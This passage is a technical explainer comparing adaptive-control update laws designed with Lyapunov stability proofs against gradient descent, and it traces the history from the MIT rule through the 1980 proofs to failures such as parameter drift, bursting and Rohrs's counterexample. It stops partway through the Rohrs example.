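# Learning rules designed around a guarantee, compared with gradient descent designed for performance

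## What a learning rule is and what can be proved about one

A learning rule, or update law, is a formula that changes a system's adjustable numbers, called parameters, in response to data. In an autopilot, the parameters may be two or three gains, each of which sets how strongly the controls respond to a signal. In a neural network, a function built from many simple connected units, they are the strengths of the connections, and there can be billions of them. Machine learning researchers mostly choose a rule because it lowers error quickly, and they usually choose some form of gradient descent. Researchers in adaptive control, the branch of engineering that deals with machines whose behaviour the designer only partly knows, choose a rule because a proof shows that the machine will stay within stated limits while its parameters are changing.

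The two traditions often use nearly the same formulas, as *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) shows. They differ more in the reasons for trusting a formula. These reasons vary in strength and are easy to confuse, so a small example helps to distinguish them.

### An autopilot with unknown gains

A standard teaching case, which Lavretsky (2024) uses in *Adaptive Control*, is an autopilot that controls how fast an aeroplane rolls. Write x for the roll rate and u for the position of the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that make the aeroplane roll. To a fair approximation,

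dx/dt = ax + bu

where a describes how the roll rate grows or dies away by itself and b how strongly the ailerons act. The designer knows neither number. Engineers call the aeroplane the plant, their general word for the physical system under control.

The designer does know how a good aeroplane should respond to the pilot's command r, and can write that down as a reference model, a simulated system whose output the plant is meant to follow. *Module 2-4*, a lecture by Zhao (2020) at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example for an equation of this form, with the reference model dxₘ/dt = −4xₘ + 4r and true values a = 1 and b = 3, which the controller does not know. The autopilot can measure the tracking error, e = x − xₘ, at every moment.

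The controller sets u = θ₁x + θ₂r, with two adjustable gains. The plant then obeys dx/dt = (1 + 3θ₁)x + 3θ₂r, which matches the reference model exactly when θ₁ = −5/3 and θ₂ = 4/3. The gap between these ideal values and the current ones is the parameter error, θ̃. Nobody can measure it, because working out the ideal values requires a and b. Subtracting one equation from the other shows how the two errors are related:

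de/dt = −4e + 3(θ̃₁x + θ̃₂r)

The known signals x and r multiply the unknown parameters and together form a vector φ, called the regressor. Wrong gains affect the tracking error e only through the bracketed term. If that term is zero, e decays to zero however wrong the gains are.

This happens easily. If the pilot holds the command at 4 and the roll rate has settled at 4, the bracket is zero whenever the two parameter errors cancel, which means θ₁ + θ₂ = −1/3. The autopilot therefore tracks perfectly with gains of −1 and 2/3, even though each is wrong by 2/3, in opposite directions.

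### Gradient descent

Gradient descent starts from a loss L(θ), a number that measures how badly the system performs with parameters θ. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the rule takes a step the other way:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − γ∇L(θₖ)

The step size γ matters even for a loss as simple as θ²/2. A step size of 0.5 halves the distance to the minimum with each update. A step size of 2.5 multiplies θ by −1.5, so the parameter crosses the minimum with each update and ends up farther from it.

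When the loss is an average over millions of examples, computing the whole gradient for every step is slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from one randomly drawn example z, or a small batch:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − γₖ∇ℓ(θₖ, zₖ)

Here ℓ is the loss on the sample alone. SGD has its own convergence theory, with conditions on the loss and on how the steps shrink. SGD also has roots in control. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes how Yakov Tsypkin proposed it in the 1960s as a common framework for adaptation and learning.

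Zhao's autopilot adjusts its gains continuously, by dθ/dt = −γφe with γ = 2. Each gain changes at a rate proportional to the tracking error times the signal that the gain multiplies. If the parameter error affected e directly, without the lag from the aeroplane's motion, this would be exactly gradient descent on e²/2. Gaudio and colleagues point out that, with the lag, a stability argument leads to the same formula for a certain class of plants. So one cannot tell from the formula alone whether the rule has a stability proof. Early adaptive autopilots used a gradient rule without such a proof, called the MIT rule, and it could make the control loop unstable.

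### Lyapunov functions

The usual tool for a stability argument comes from the Russian mathematician Alexander Lyapunov, who published it in 1892. Take the simplest stable system, dx/dt = −x, and define V = x²/2. This V is never negative, and it is zero only when the system is at rest at x = 0. Its rate of change follows from the chain rule:

dV/dt = x · dx/dt = −x²

V therefore decreases whenever x is not zero, and x must shrink with it. Lavretsky compares V to the energy of a machine with friction, or to a bowl whose sides the state can only move down.

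This argument is useful when the equation is partly unknown, though it is hardly needed for this system, whose equation is easy to solve. If −x is replaced by −c(x), where c is any continuous function with the same sign as x, then dV/dt = −x·c(x). This is still negative, so the conclusion holds even if c is unknown. One short calculation therefore covers a whole family of systems, which is what a designer needs when the plant is not known exactly.

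To cover learning as well, V has to include the parameter error. Lavretsky gives a compact example with one unknown parameter and a bounded, continuous signal w(t):

de/dt = −e + θ̃w, dθ̃/dt = −ew

With V = e² + θ̃², dV/dt = 2e(−e + θ̃w) + 2θ̃(−ew). The two terms in eθ̃w cancel, which leaves dV/dt = −2e². A designer chooses the update law so that these terms cancel.

Suppose e = 1 and θ̃ = 2 at the start, so V = 5. V can never rise, so neither error can exceed √5, about 2.24. V also cannot fall below zero, so the integral of 2e² over all future time cannot exceed 5. Since e cannot jump, it cannot keep returning to any fixed nonzero size without pushing the integral above 5, so it must go to zero. (The formal version of this step is Barbalat's lemma.) Nothing more follows about θ̃, because it does not appear in dV/dt. If w is always zero, for example, e goes to zero but θ̃ stays at 2.

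### A ladder of guarantees

Stability proofs in adaptive control end in one of several claims, and each needs its own argument.

The weakest guarantee is that all signals stay bounded, so the roll rate, aileron command and gains never grow without limit. But it may not specify how large the error can get. A frictionless pendulum, for example, stays bounded but never settles, and a harder push makes it swing wider.

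A stronger claim is that the error is uniformly ultimately bounded, meaning that it enters a region of known form within a finite time and stays there, without necessarily reaching zero. If a gust d, never larger than 0.1 in size, is added to the simple system above, then dx/dt = −x + d and dV/dt = −x² + xd, which is negative whenever x is larger than 0.1 in size. From any starting point, x therefore enters any band around zero slightly wider than ±0.1. If the gust stays at 0.1, x settles at 0.1. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, give an example of a simulated four-rotor drone whose neural network cannot fit the unknown forces exactly. In that example, V falls only while a filtered version of the tracking error exceeds the network's fitting error divided by a control gain, which they set at 20. The formula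 for this threshold is explicit, but the designer can usually only assume a limit for the fitting error.

The next guarantee is that the tracking error converges to zero, which both Lavretsky's example and Zhao's autopilot achieve when there are no disturbances. The guarantee sets no limit on how long convergence takes, and the error can grow first. In the example above, it may grow from 1 to nearly 2.24 before shrinking.

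The last claim is that the parameters become correct. This requires persistent excitation, which means that the signals vary enough to tell the parameters apart. In Zhao's example, the oscillating command 4 sin(3t) meets this condition, but a constant command of 4 does not. Good tracking can even hinder learning, because the update is proportional to e and shrinks to zero as e does.

None of these claims implies the next. A bound on the tracking error also does not by itself bound the parameters, so a designer who needs both bounds has to prove them separately.

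Adaptive control researchers generally regard the gap between tracking and learning as an advantage. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that a controller can behave safely before it has learned the plant, and even if it never does. *Control-oriented meta-learning*, a 2022 paper on preparing such controllers from data, describes the principle as learning parameters on a "need-to-know" basis. That priority seems right for an aeroplane, but it means that excellent tracking is poor evidence that the controller has a correct model.

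Machine learning theorists who study rules that learn from a stream of data usually prove a bound on regret instead. Regret is the rule's total loss over T steps minus the total loss of the best single fixed choice of parameters in hindsight. *Regret Analysis* (Gibson and Acharya, 2025) gives the standard proof that, for bowl-shaped (convex) losses with bounded gradients, gradient descent with shrinking step sizes keeps regret below a constant times √T, so average regret per step tends to zero. But a rule whose loss is 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and zero otherwise, also has a total loss of about √T, and it never stops making errors. Such errors would be easier to tolerate in an advertising system than in an autopilot.

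Gibson and Acharya then analyse gradient descent as a control engineer would. They scale each step by the size of the regressor and take the squared parameter error as V. The prediction error goes to zero, and the total squared prediction error stays below a fixed constant however long the rule runs, although the parameters may never become correct. This result is stronger than the regret bound, but it assumes that a linear model with the right parameters fits the data perfectly. The regret bound holds without that assumption, even if an adversary picks the losses.

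### Learning in operation and learning from stored data

All the claims on the ladder are guarantees about a system that is still learning, whereas a guarantee about the trained system has to hold after learning stops, on new inputs.

The autopilot shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the gains are −1 and 2/3, tracking is perfect, and an engineer switches the learning off. The pilot then changes the command from a steady 4 to 4 sin(3t). The reference model's output oscillates between −3.2 and 3.2, while the aeroplane, with its gains frozen, reaches only about 2.2 in each direction. The proof correctly guarantees that the error would have returned to zero with the update law still running, but it doesn't cover an autopilot that has stopped adjusting its gains.

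In most machine learning, engineers train a network on stored data, fix its parameters and then put it to use. *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems*, a 2026 paper on networks that adapt in use, points out that this procedure does not by itself define a stable system for learning in operation. Offline training rarely needs to define one, because a bad intermediate step on a computer wastes only time and electricity. Gaudio and colleagues note that researchers can therefore accept some chance of failure in exchange for better parameters. These researchers worry mainly about generalization, meaning low error on data outside the training set, which is a property of the trained network.

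The two settings also differ in whether the parameters affect the data. In a stored data set, the next example is the same whatever the current parameters are. In an aeroplane's control loop, the parameters affect how the ailerons move, and the aeroplane's resulting motion is the next piece of data. A bad update can therefore produce enormous inputs that make the following update worse, so a control theorist has to prove that the inputs stay bounded, which a theorist of online learning can reasonably assume.

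A network trained offline meets this problem as soon as it is connected to a machine. In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) analyses a frozen network that assists a conventional controller. Any remaining error in the network's parameters pushes the machine slightly at every step, and the pushes accumulate through the control loop. If the loop carries 90 per cent of a deviation into the next step, a constant push of 0.01 eventually shifts the machine's state by 0.1, and the network is then working on states it did not train on. In Lippi's simulation of a stiffening joint, like one an exoskeleton might have, the frozen network drifted off course, while a network that kept learning in small, limited steps recovered. The analysis is local and assumes that the conventional controller already keeps the loop stable, so it is not a general theory of frozen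 networks.

Proofs about controllers that learn in operation hold only under certain conditions. Annaswamy and Fradkov list what a designer must typically know in advance, even for a linear plant, including the sign of the plant's gain. For the autopilot, this means knowing which way the ailerons turn the aeroplane. If the sign were reversed, the same update law would push the controller's gains the wrong way. Given this knowledge, the controller needs no training runs and can start from any initial gains. *Online Active Learning Architecture for Safety-Critical Control Systems*, another 2026 paper, names scalability as the main constraint on adaptive learning. By contrast, Annaswamy and Fradkov wrote in 2021 that no analysis guaranteed that the weights of extensively trained neural controllers would converge.

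Whether a learning rule chosen for its proof gives more assurance than one chosen for its performance therefore depends on what the proof establishes and whether its assumptions hold for the real plant. Any added assurance also has to be weighed against limits on what the resulting system can do and how large it can grow.

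## The MIT rule and its replacement, 1958 to 1980

The fast aircraft of the 1950s flew at such different speeds and altitudes that one fixed set of autopilot gains worked over only a small part of their range. Annaswamy and Fradkov say this problem was the main motive for early adaptive control. In January 1959 the Wright Air Development Center, a US Air Force laboratory, held a two-day symposium on autopilots that adjust themselves. *Proceedings Of The Self Adaptive Flight Control Systems Symposium* (Gregory, 1959) collected 470 pages of designs and flight tests. Philip Whitaker and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had published their design in 1958, and engineers came to call its update law the MIT rule.

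### Gradient descent on the squared error

Whitaker's autopilot compared the aeroplane with a reference model and changed each gain k according to the tracking error e:

dk/dt = −g · e · ∂e/∂k

This is gradient descent on e²/2 in continuous time, and g sets the speed of adaptation. The factor ∂e/∂k is the rate at which the error changes with the gain. Calculating it requires the plant's equations, which the designer does not know.

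Kezer, Whitaker and Osburn (1965), in the patent *Model reference adaptive control system*, describe how the group solved this problem. Once the gains are right, the aeroplane behaves like the reference model, so a copy of the model can replace the aeroplane in the calculation. A circuit passes the signal at the adjustable gain through this copy, multiplies the result by the tracking error, and changes the gain at a rate proportional to the product. All the gains change at once during ordinary flight, whereas earlier versions had needed test pulses and engineers had tuned the gains one after another.

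The inventors acknowledged two approximations in the patent. The first is using the model as a substitute for the aeroplane, which is inaccurate while the gains are far from their best values. They argued that only the direction of the adjustment had to be right, and that it would be right on average as long as the outputs of model and aeroplane differed in phase by less than 90 degrees. The second is treating each gain as a constant although the circuit is changing it, which adds an error that depends on how fast the gains change. Their evidence that neither approximation mattered came from trials, including some in which the rule recovered from initial gains that made the loop unstable.

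Their worked example was the roll control of a supersonic transport. At Mach 3.5 and 75,000 feet, two gains came close to their best values within a single manoeuvre. Across five flight conditions, the main gain settled at values from 0.138, during acceleration to cruising speed, to 2.53, at landing, while the integrated squared error stayed about the same. No fixed gain could have kept the error that steady, so the rule was attractive even without a proof.

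### Why a larger command could make the loop unstable

By the mid-1960s the MIT rule was popular but had little theory behind it. Parks (1966), in *Liapunov redesign of model reference adaptive control systems*, called it "heuristically based" and noted that even quite simple systems could become unstable for certain inputs. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, lists the rule's "unpredictable failure" among the reasons practitioners distrusted adaptive control.

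Anderson's analysis involves only one unknown number, the plant's gain kₚ. The plant is kₚZ(s) and the reference model is kₘZ(s), where Z(s) is a transfer function, a compact way of writing a differential equation in which s stands for the rate of change. For example, Z = 1/(s + 1) means that the output y obeys dy/dt = −y + input. The plant and the model differ only in gain. The controller multiplies the command r by its own gain k before passing it to the plant, so the plant matches the model when k = kₘ/kₚ.

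For a constant k, the derivative ∂e/∂k is kₚ times the command after it has passed through Z. The model output yₘ is kₘ times the same signal. The MIT rule therefore becomes

dk/dt = −g · e · yₘ

with the constant kₚ/kₘ absorbed into g. The model is an exact substitute for the plant in this case, so the first of the patent's approximations does no harm. Any trouble has to come from the second one, the treatment of a changing gain as a constant.

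Suppose the pilot holds the command at R, and Z passes a steady signal unchanged, so that yₘ settles at kₘR. The gain then changes at the rate −g·kₘ·R·e, and each change in the gain affects e through kₚ·R·Z. Deviations from the correct gain grow or shrink like eˢᵗ, where s solves the characteristic equation

s + g·kₘ·kₚ·R²·Z(s) = 0

The loop is unstable if any solution has a positive real part. The command appears squared because it enters the loop twice, once when k multiplies it on the way to the plant and once through yₘ in the update law.

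With the first-order lag Z = 1/(s + 1), no constant command can destabilize the loop. With a second-order lag, Z = 1/(s² + as + b), the equation becomes

s³ + as² + bs + g·kₘ·kₚ·R² = 0

and a standard test shows that the loop is unstable when g·kₘ·kₚ·R² exceeds ab. (If b is not 1, the steady value of yₘ contains an extra factor 1/b, which g can absorb.)

If a = b = kₘ = kₚ = 1, the loop is stable for g below 1 when the command has size 1, but only for g below 0.25 when the command has size 2. An engineer who chose g = 0.5 and tested with a command of 1 would see an oscillation whose amplitude halves about every four seconds. If the pilot then doubled the command, the amplitude would double about every four seconds, with no change in the aeroplane or the autopilot.

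Delay causes the instability. At the stability limit, the loop oscillates at one radian per second. At that frequency, the plant's output lags its input by a quarter of a cycle, and the gain, which accumulates past errors, lags by another quarter. The correction therefore arrives half a cycle late and reinforces the oscillation. Annaswamy and Fradkov also attribute the rule's instability to phase lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters.

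A designer could choose g to suit the largest expected command, but learning would then be slow whenever commands were small. With g just below 0.25 and a command of 0.2, the gain error in this example takes about 100 seconds to fall by two thirds. The safe value of g also depends on kₚ, which the designer does not know.

### The Lyapunov redesign

*Survey of Adaptive Control Using Liapunov Design* (Lindorff and Carroll, 1972) credits Rang, Shackcloth and Butchart, and Parks with the first use of Lyapunov's method to find adaptive laws with guaranteed stability. Parks built on a paper that Butchart and Shackcloth presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in September 1965. They started from a Lyapunov function V and looked for a rule that would make it decrease, instead of choosing a rule first and then checking whether it was stable.

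The derivation is short for the first-order lag Z = 1/(s + 1) with kₚ positive. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives

de/dt = −e + (kₚk − kₘ)r

The bracket is the parameter error, expressed as a difference in overall strength. Take

V = e²/2 + (kₚk − kₘ)²/(2g·kₚ)

which is never negative, and is zero only when both the tracking error and the parameter error are zero. Its rate of change is

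dV/dt = −e² + (kₚk − kₘ)(e·r + (1/g)·dk/dt)

The controller cannot compute kₚk − kₘ, so the designer needs the bracket beside it to vanish. Choosing

dk/dt = −g · e · r

does this, and leaves dV/dt = −e². V can never rise, so e and k stay bounded. If the command is bounded too, e goes to zero, by the same argument as in the earlier example with one unknown parameter. The unknown kₚ appears in V but not in the update law. The controller needs to know only its sign.

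Compared with the MIT rule, one signal has changed: r has replaced yₘ. In return the designer gets a guarantee for every positive g and every bounded command, including commands that vary quickly. The same V shows what goes wrong in the proof if yₘ stays in the law:

dV/dt = −e² + (kₚk − kₘ)·e·(r − yₘ)

Suppose e = 1, the parameter error is 2, and the pilot has just moved the command to 2 while the model's output is still zero. V then rises at a rate of 3 under the MIT rule, but falls at a rate of 1 under the redesigned law. Because V can rise under the MIT rule, this V cannot be used to prove the rule stable on this plant, though the rule may still be stable. The extra term is largest just after the command changes. If kₘ = 1 and the command stays constant, yₘ converges to r and the two laws become the same.

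The two designs are also meant to reduce different quantities. Whitaker's loss contains only the tracking error, and Annaswamy and Fradkov remark that, in hindsight, this loss amounts to part of a Lyapunov function. Parks's Lyapunov function V also includes the parameter error, because a wrong gain can increase the tracking error again later.

The resulting bound can be surprisingly strong. If kₚ = kₘ = 1 and the system starts from rest with k = 0, so that the controls do nothing at first, then V starts at 1/(2g) and |e| can never exceed 1/√g. With g = 1, the error stays within 1 even if the pilot commands 100, because r appears in the update law and a large command makes the gain change very fast. The bound depends on the plant still obeying its first-order equation at that speed.

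### When the two approaches give the same law

If the plant has no lag, Z = 1 and yₘ = kₘr, so the MIT rule and the redesigned law differ only by a constant factor. The same holds for any number of parameters if the error depends on them instantaneously, as e = θ̃ᵀφ, where θ̃ is the vector of parameter errors and φ is the regressor. Gradient descent on e²/2 then gives the law dθ/dt = −γφe. If V is the squared length of θ̃ divided by 2γ, this law also gives dV/dt = −e².

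When there is a lag, Gaudio and colleagues require the transfer function from parameter error to tracking error to be strictly positive real for the two to agree. Roughly, this means that the transfer function is stable and its output stays less than 90 degrees out of phase with its input at every frequency. The tracking error then points, on average, in the same direction as the parameter error that caused it, so an update proportional to φe is a correction in the right direction. The lag 1/(s + 1) meets the condition because its phase lag approaches 90 degrees at high frequencies without reaching it.

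Annaswamy and Fradkov also show that the Lyapunov law is gradient descent on a different loss, which includes the rate of change of the squared error. In the first-order example, this loss is e·(kₚk − kₘ)·r, with e held fixed when taking the gradient. This loss is linear in k, so it has no minimum. The reason to trust the law is still that V decreases.

### The limit of Parks's proof

Replacing yₘ by r does not prevent instability with the second-order plant in Anderson's example. With kₘ = 1 and a constant command R, the redesigned law gives the same equation, s³ + s² + s + gR² = 0, so the loop is unstable when gR² exceeds 1. The Lyapunov argument fails because 1/(s² + s + 1) is not positive real. Its lag reaches 90 degrees at one radian per second and approaches 180 degrees at higher frequencies.

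Control engineers describe this difficulty with the plant's relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate the output before the input appears directly. It is one for the first-order plant, since the input appears in dy/dt, and two for the second-order plant. Each increase of one in relative degree adds 90° of lag at high frequencies, so a transfer function with a relative degree of two or more cannot be positive real. A transfer function with a relative degree of one can also fail to be positive real if its lag is too large at some middle frequency.

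Parks's way out was to use derivatives of the error. If the controller can measure de/dt as well as e, and uses dk/dt = −g(e + de/dt)r, the equation for the second-order plant becomes

s³ + s² + (1 + gR²)s + gR² = 0

which is stable for every positive g and every R. But the loop may still behave badly. With g = 1, its oscillation halves about every three seconds for a command of 1 and about every eight seconds for a command of 2. Lindorff and Carroll describe the same trend in the systems they review, where a larger command makes the loop less well damped although it cannot go unstable. Researchers treated this by adding a term that responds to the present error at once, alongside the part of the gain that accumulates past errors.

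Differentiation is a more serious problem, because it amplifies measurement noise. The supersonic transport in Whitaker's patent has three successive lags: the aileron servo responds to its signal, the roll rate responds to the ailerons, and the roll angle accumulates the roll rate. Its relative degree is therefore three, so the law would need two derivatives of the error. Lindorff and Carroll also point out that Parks's version without derivatives covered only a plant whose overall strength was unknown and which otherwise matched the model. Feuer and Morse (1978), in *Adaptive Control of Single-Input, Single-Output Linear Systems*, call Parks's stability analysis incomplete. In 1966, then, the proof did not cover the kind of aeroplane for which Whitaker's group had designed its rule.

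### The proofs of 1978 to 1980

The route past this limit was to change the error instead of differentiating it. In 1974 Richard Monopoli proposed an augmented error, which adds to e a correction that the controller can compute from signals it already has. For Anderson's example with kₚ = kₘ = 1, it is

ε = e + k·Z[r] − Z[k·r]

where Z[r] is the signal that comes out when r passes through the lag. The tracking error is Z[k·r] − Z[r]. When the two are added, the terms in Z[k·r] cancel, and ε = (k − 1)·yₘ. The augmented error depends on the parameter error instantaneously, so gradient descent and the Lyapunov method agree again. Putting ε in place of e in the MIT rule gives dk/dt = −g(k − 1)yₘ². For any steady nonzero command, k now goes to 1, however large g and R are.

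The correction k·Z[r] − Z[k·r] is zero whenever k is constant. It therefore supplies what Whitaker's derivation had left out, the effect of changing a gain while the plant is still responding to its earlier values. (Since kₚ is unknown in practice, the controller also has to estimate a multiplier for the correction.)

This did not establish stability for a complete control loop. A general adaptive controller feeds back the plant's output, so the regressor contains signals that the controller helped produce. The Lyapunov argument bounds ε and the parameter errors, but e is the difference between ε and the correction, so e and the correction could still grow together. Valavani (1980), in *Stability and Convergence of Adaptive Control Algorithms*, points out that the standard proof that the error vanishes is circular in a feedback loop, because it assumes a bounded plant input, which is part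 of what has to be proved. According to Feuer and Morse, Monopoli's stability argument contained errors. Narendra and Lin, in *Stable Discrete Adaptive Control*, called the proof of overall stability "probably the single most important problem" to come out of this work.

Feuer and Morse presented a controller that uses no differentiators. They proved that for any bounded command and any starting state, all signals and gains stay bounded and the tracking error goes to zero. They believed it was the first controller with such a proof for a reasonably large class of plants. The designer has to know an upper limit on the order of the plant's equation, its exact relative degree and the sign of its gain. The plant's zeros must also be stable, because the controller achieves perfect tracking partly by cancelling them. If one were unstable, the control signal could grow without limit while the output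 looked perfect.

This required an additional control signal built from a long chain of polynomial formulas. The two authors called their controller "admittedly complex", and Valavani judged it too complex for practical use.

Simpler controllers followed almost at once. Valavani credits three works with settling the question, all circulated as reports between November 1978 and April 1979. One was by Stephen Morse, and the other two appeared back to back in a journal in June 1980. Narendra, Lin and Valavani (1980), in *Stable adaptive controller design, part II*, added a feedback term which ensures that the integral of the parameters' squared speed over all future time is finite, so the parameters may keep moving but cannot keep moving fast.

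That fact removes the circularity from the argument. Valavani outlines the proof by writing the plant's output as a bounded signal plus a remainder, and showing that the remainder becomes small compared with the largest output so far. For example, if the bounded part never exceeds 10 and the remainder never exceeds half of the largest output so far, then the largest output M satisfies M ≤ 10 + M/2, so the output never exceeds 20. Once the output is bounded, so are the other signals, and the tracking error goes to zero by the usual argument.

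Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines (1980), in *Discrete-time multivariable adaptive control*, proved the corresponding result for controllers that act in discrete steps, as a digital computer does, on plants with several inputs and outputs. They came to the problem from optimization. Two of their algorithms were projection rules, which move the parameter estimates towards values that fit the latest measurement. A third was recursive least squares, which refits the model to all past data as each new measurement arrives. Valavani found that these rules also satisfied the positive-real condition, contrary to what researchers had first believed, even though the rules were not designed to satisfy it. A rule from optimization could therefore have a global stability proof if its designer chose the error signal and the size of the parameter updates with the whole control loop in mind.

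Valavani reports that in simulations of these controllers, the parameters almost never reached their correct values, even when the output error went to zero. More seriously, the proofs covered only linear plants with constant parameters and no disturbances. They also gave no rate of convergence. By April 1981, Narendra and Peterson were treating global stability for undisturbed systems as established and had turned to external disturbances (*Bounded Error Adaptive Control Part II*). Rohrs's counterexample soon showed that plants with slightly more lag than the designer's equations allowed were also a problem.

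## How proved rules failed, 1979 to 1985

The proofs of 1978 to 1980 assume an undisturbed plant of known relative degree, and no real machine fits that description. According to España and Praly (1993), researchers found in 1979 that bounded disturbances and commands may produce unbounded outputs unless the parameters stay bounded. Over the next few years, control theorists worked out how this happens. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (1984), by Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotovic, lists five mechanisms, beginning with parameter drift.

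### Parameter drift

Consider the plant dx/dt = 2x + u + d, where d is a disturbance that the designer has ignored. Left alone, x grows exponentially. The controller has to bring it to zero, and uses

u = −(θ + 1)x, dθ/dt = x²

The loop then follows dx/dt = (1 − θ)x + d, which is stable once θ exceeds 1. Without the disturbance d, there is a short proof of convergence using V = x²/2 + (θ − 2)²/2. The terms in θ cancel, leaving dV/dt = −x², so x goes to zero and θ settles.

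The disturbance adds a term, giving dV/dt = −x² + xd. For positive d, this is positive whenever x lies between 0 and d, so V rises while the controller holds x slightly above zero. Suppose d stays at 1. Once θ is well above 1, x stays near 1/(θ − 1), the value at which the control and the disturbance balance. The update law becomes dθ/dt = 1/(θ − 1)², so (θ − 1)³ grows as 3t. After 9 seconds θ is about 4 and x about 0.33. After 9,000 seconds θ is about 31 and x about 0.033. The error x keeps shrinking, but the gain θ grows without limit because x² is never negative, so the law cannot lower θ.

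In the designer's equations this does no harm, since a higher gain suppresses the disturbance better. But a real actuator takes time to respond. If u passes through two lags of 0.05 seconds each, deviations at a fixed θ grow or shrink according to

0.0025s³ + 0.095s² + 0.8s + (θ − 1) = 0

The loop is unstable when 0.0025(θ − 1) exceeds 0.095 × 0.8, which happens when θ is above 31.4. The drifting gain reaches that value after 30.4³/3, or about 9,400, seconds. After more than two and a half hours of steadily improving control, the loop starts to oscillate about three times a second. The oscillation increases x², which drives θ up even faster.

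A smaller disturbance only postpones the failure. Since (θ − 1)³ grows as 3d²t, a disturbance of 0.1 takes a hundred times as long to destabilize the loop, about eleven days, so an engineer who tested the controller for a week would see nothing wrong.

The same kind of law can fail even without a disturbance if the design neglects a lag in the plant. In *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control*, Ioannou and Kokotovic (1982) studied a similar plant whose gain K follows dK/dt = γy², where y is the output and γ is the learning speed. If the plant's growth rate is 4 and the neglected lag is 0.05 seconds, the loop is stable only for constant gains between 4 and 16. In their simulations, the controller brought y from a starting value of 1 to zero with γ = 5. The output grew without bound when they raised the starting value to 2.4, γ to 30, or the lag to 0.07 seconds. The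 proof that ignores the lag covers every starting state and every positive γ, but with the lag included, Ioannou and Kokotovic could prove stability only from a limited region of starting states, which shrinks as γ rises.

### Bursting and persistent excitation

A controller with several unknowns has another weakness. As with the roll autopilot, many combinations of its parameters can produce the same output, and a disturbance can push the parameters from one to another without any visible effect. Persistent excitation rules this out. The regressor φ is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number δ such that, for every time t,

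∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ δI, integrating from t to t + T

where I is the identity matrix. In other words, for every direction v of length 1 in parameter space, the integral of (φᵀv)² over each window is at least δ. A parameter error in any direction must therefore show up in the output within time T. The regressor (sin t, cos t) passes the test, because over a window of 2π seconds the integral is π in every direction. The constant regressor (1, 1) fails it however long the window, because opposite errors cancel.

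Steady operation conflicts with this condition. An autopilot that holds its course well keeps its signals nearly constant, so the designer would have to keep shaking the aeroplane to identify all the parameters. Ioannou and Kokotovic rule out doing this with square waves or random signals, which they call the "traditional favorites" of adaptive control researchers, because the high frequencies in these signals excite the lags that the designer left out of the model.

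The Swedish control theorist Karl Johan Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives a very simple loop that shows what can happen without excitation. The plant moves in discrete steps:

y(t + 1) = θ₀y(t) + a + u(t)

The designer's model omits the constant a. The controller applies u = −θ̂y + y₀, where θ̂ is its estimate of θ₀ and y₀ is the target output. While y is constant, the measurements determine only the sum θ₀y + a, and the estimator attributes all of it to θ₀. With θ₀ = 1.5, a = 0.9 and y₀ = 1, the estimate settles at 2.4 and the output equals y₀.

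The wrong estimate matters when something disturbs the output. With θ̂ fixed, the loop multiplies any small deviation by θ₀ − θ̂, here −0.9, at each step, so the deviation changes sign each time and dies away slowly. With Åström's other settings, the resting point becomes unstable once a exceeds about 0.95. The estimate then climbs towards its wrong value, and the output begins to oscillate with growing amplitude. These oscillations supply the missing excitation needed to tell θ₀y from a, and the estimate falls back towards 1.5. The output settles, the excitation disappears, and the estimate climbs again. In Åström's simulations, long quiet periods alternate with sudden large errors, a pattern control engineers call bursting.

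*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proved that, for a wide class of estimators, even a small disturbance can lead to a large burst. The measured output is y = φᵀθ* + d, where θ* holds the true parameters and d is the disturbance. Suppose that d never exceeds 0.01, that φ can have a size of up to 1, and that the estimator can choose some parameter vector θ₀ at a distance of 10 from θ*. During a quiet period, let φ vary in all directions but stay smaller than 0.001. The outputs predicted by θ₀ and θ* then differ by less than 0.01, so a disturbance within its limit can make the measurements fit θ₀ exactly, and the estimator converges to θ₀. If φ then jumps to its full size in the direction of θ₀ − θ*, the prediction is wrong by about 10. If the limit on the disturbance were a thousand times smaller, a quiet period with φ a thousand times smaller would lead to nearly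 the same burst.

The regressor in this construction satisfies the integral condition throughout the quiet period, but with a very small δ. To prevent bursts, excitation therefore has to be strong relative to the disturbance, and a proof that assumes only that δ is positive does not capture this requirement. The result also covers estimators that keep their estimates inside a fixed set, for example by projection, in which case the width of the set limits the size of the burst. Tsakalis attributes bursting to the aim of fitting recent data, regardless of the formula the estimator uses.

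The same can happen without a disturbance if the true parameters change slowly. While φ is zero, they can move from one end of the allowed set to the other, and no estimator can detect the change until the signals return.

### Rohrs's counterexample

Charles Rohrs reported the most influential failure in his 1982 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. One of his supervisors, Lena Valavani, had co-authored one of the 1980 proofs. Rohrs tested four families of continuous-time rules and three of discrete-time rules, including those with the new global proofs. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) contains the published example, which uses the simplest of these rules.

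The designer believes that the plant is 2/(s + 1), a first-order lag, and wants it to follow the reference model 3/(s + 3). The controller applies u = k₁r + k₂y, for which the ideal gains are k₁ = 1.5 and k₂ = −1. Each gain changes at a rate equal to minus the tracking error times the signal that the gain multiplies. The real plant is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The second factor represents the unmodelled dynamics, the real behaviour that the designer's equations leave out. It raises the relative degree from one to three, which breaks the assumption behind the proof. In other respects it looks harmless, because it is heavily damped and, at one radian per second, adds less than 8 degrees of lag to the 45 degrees of the first-order plant. With constant gains, the loop stays stable until k₂ falls to about −17.

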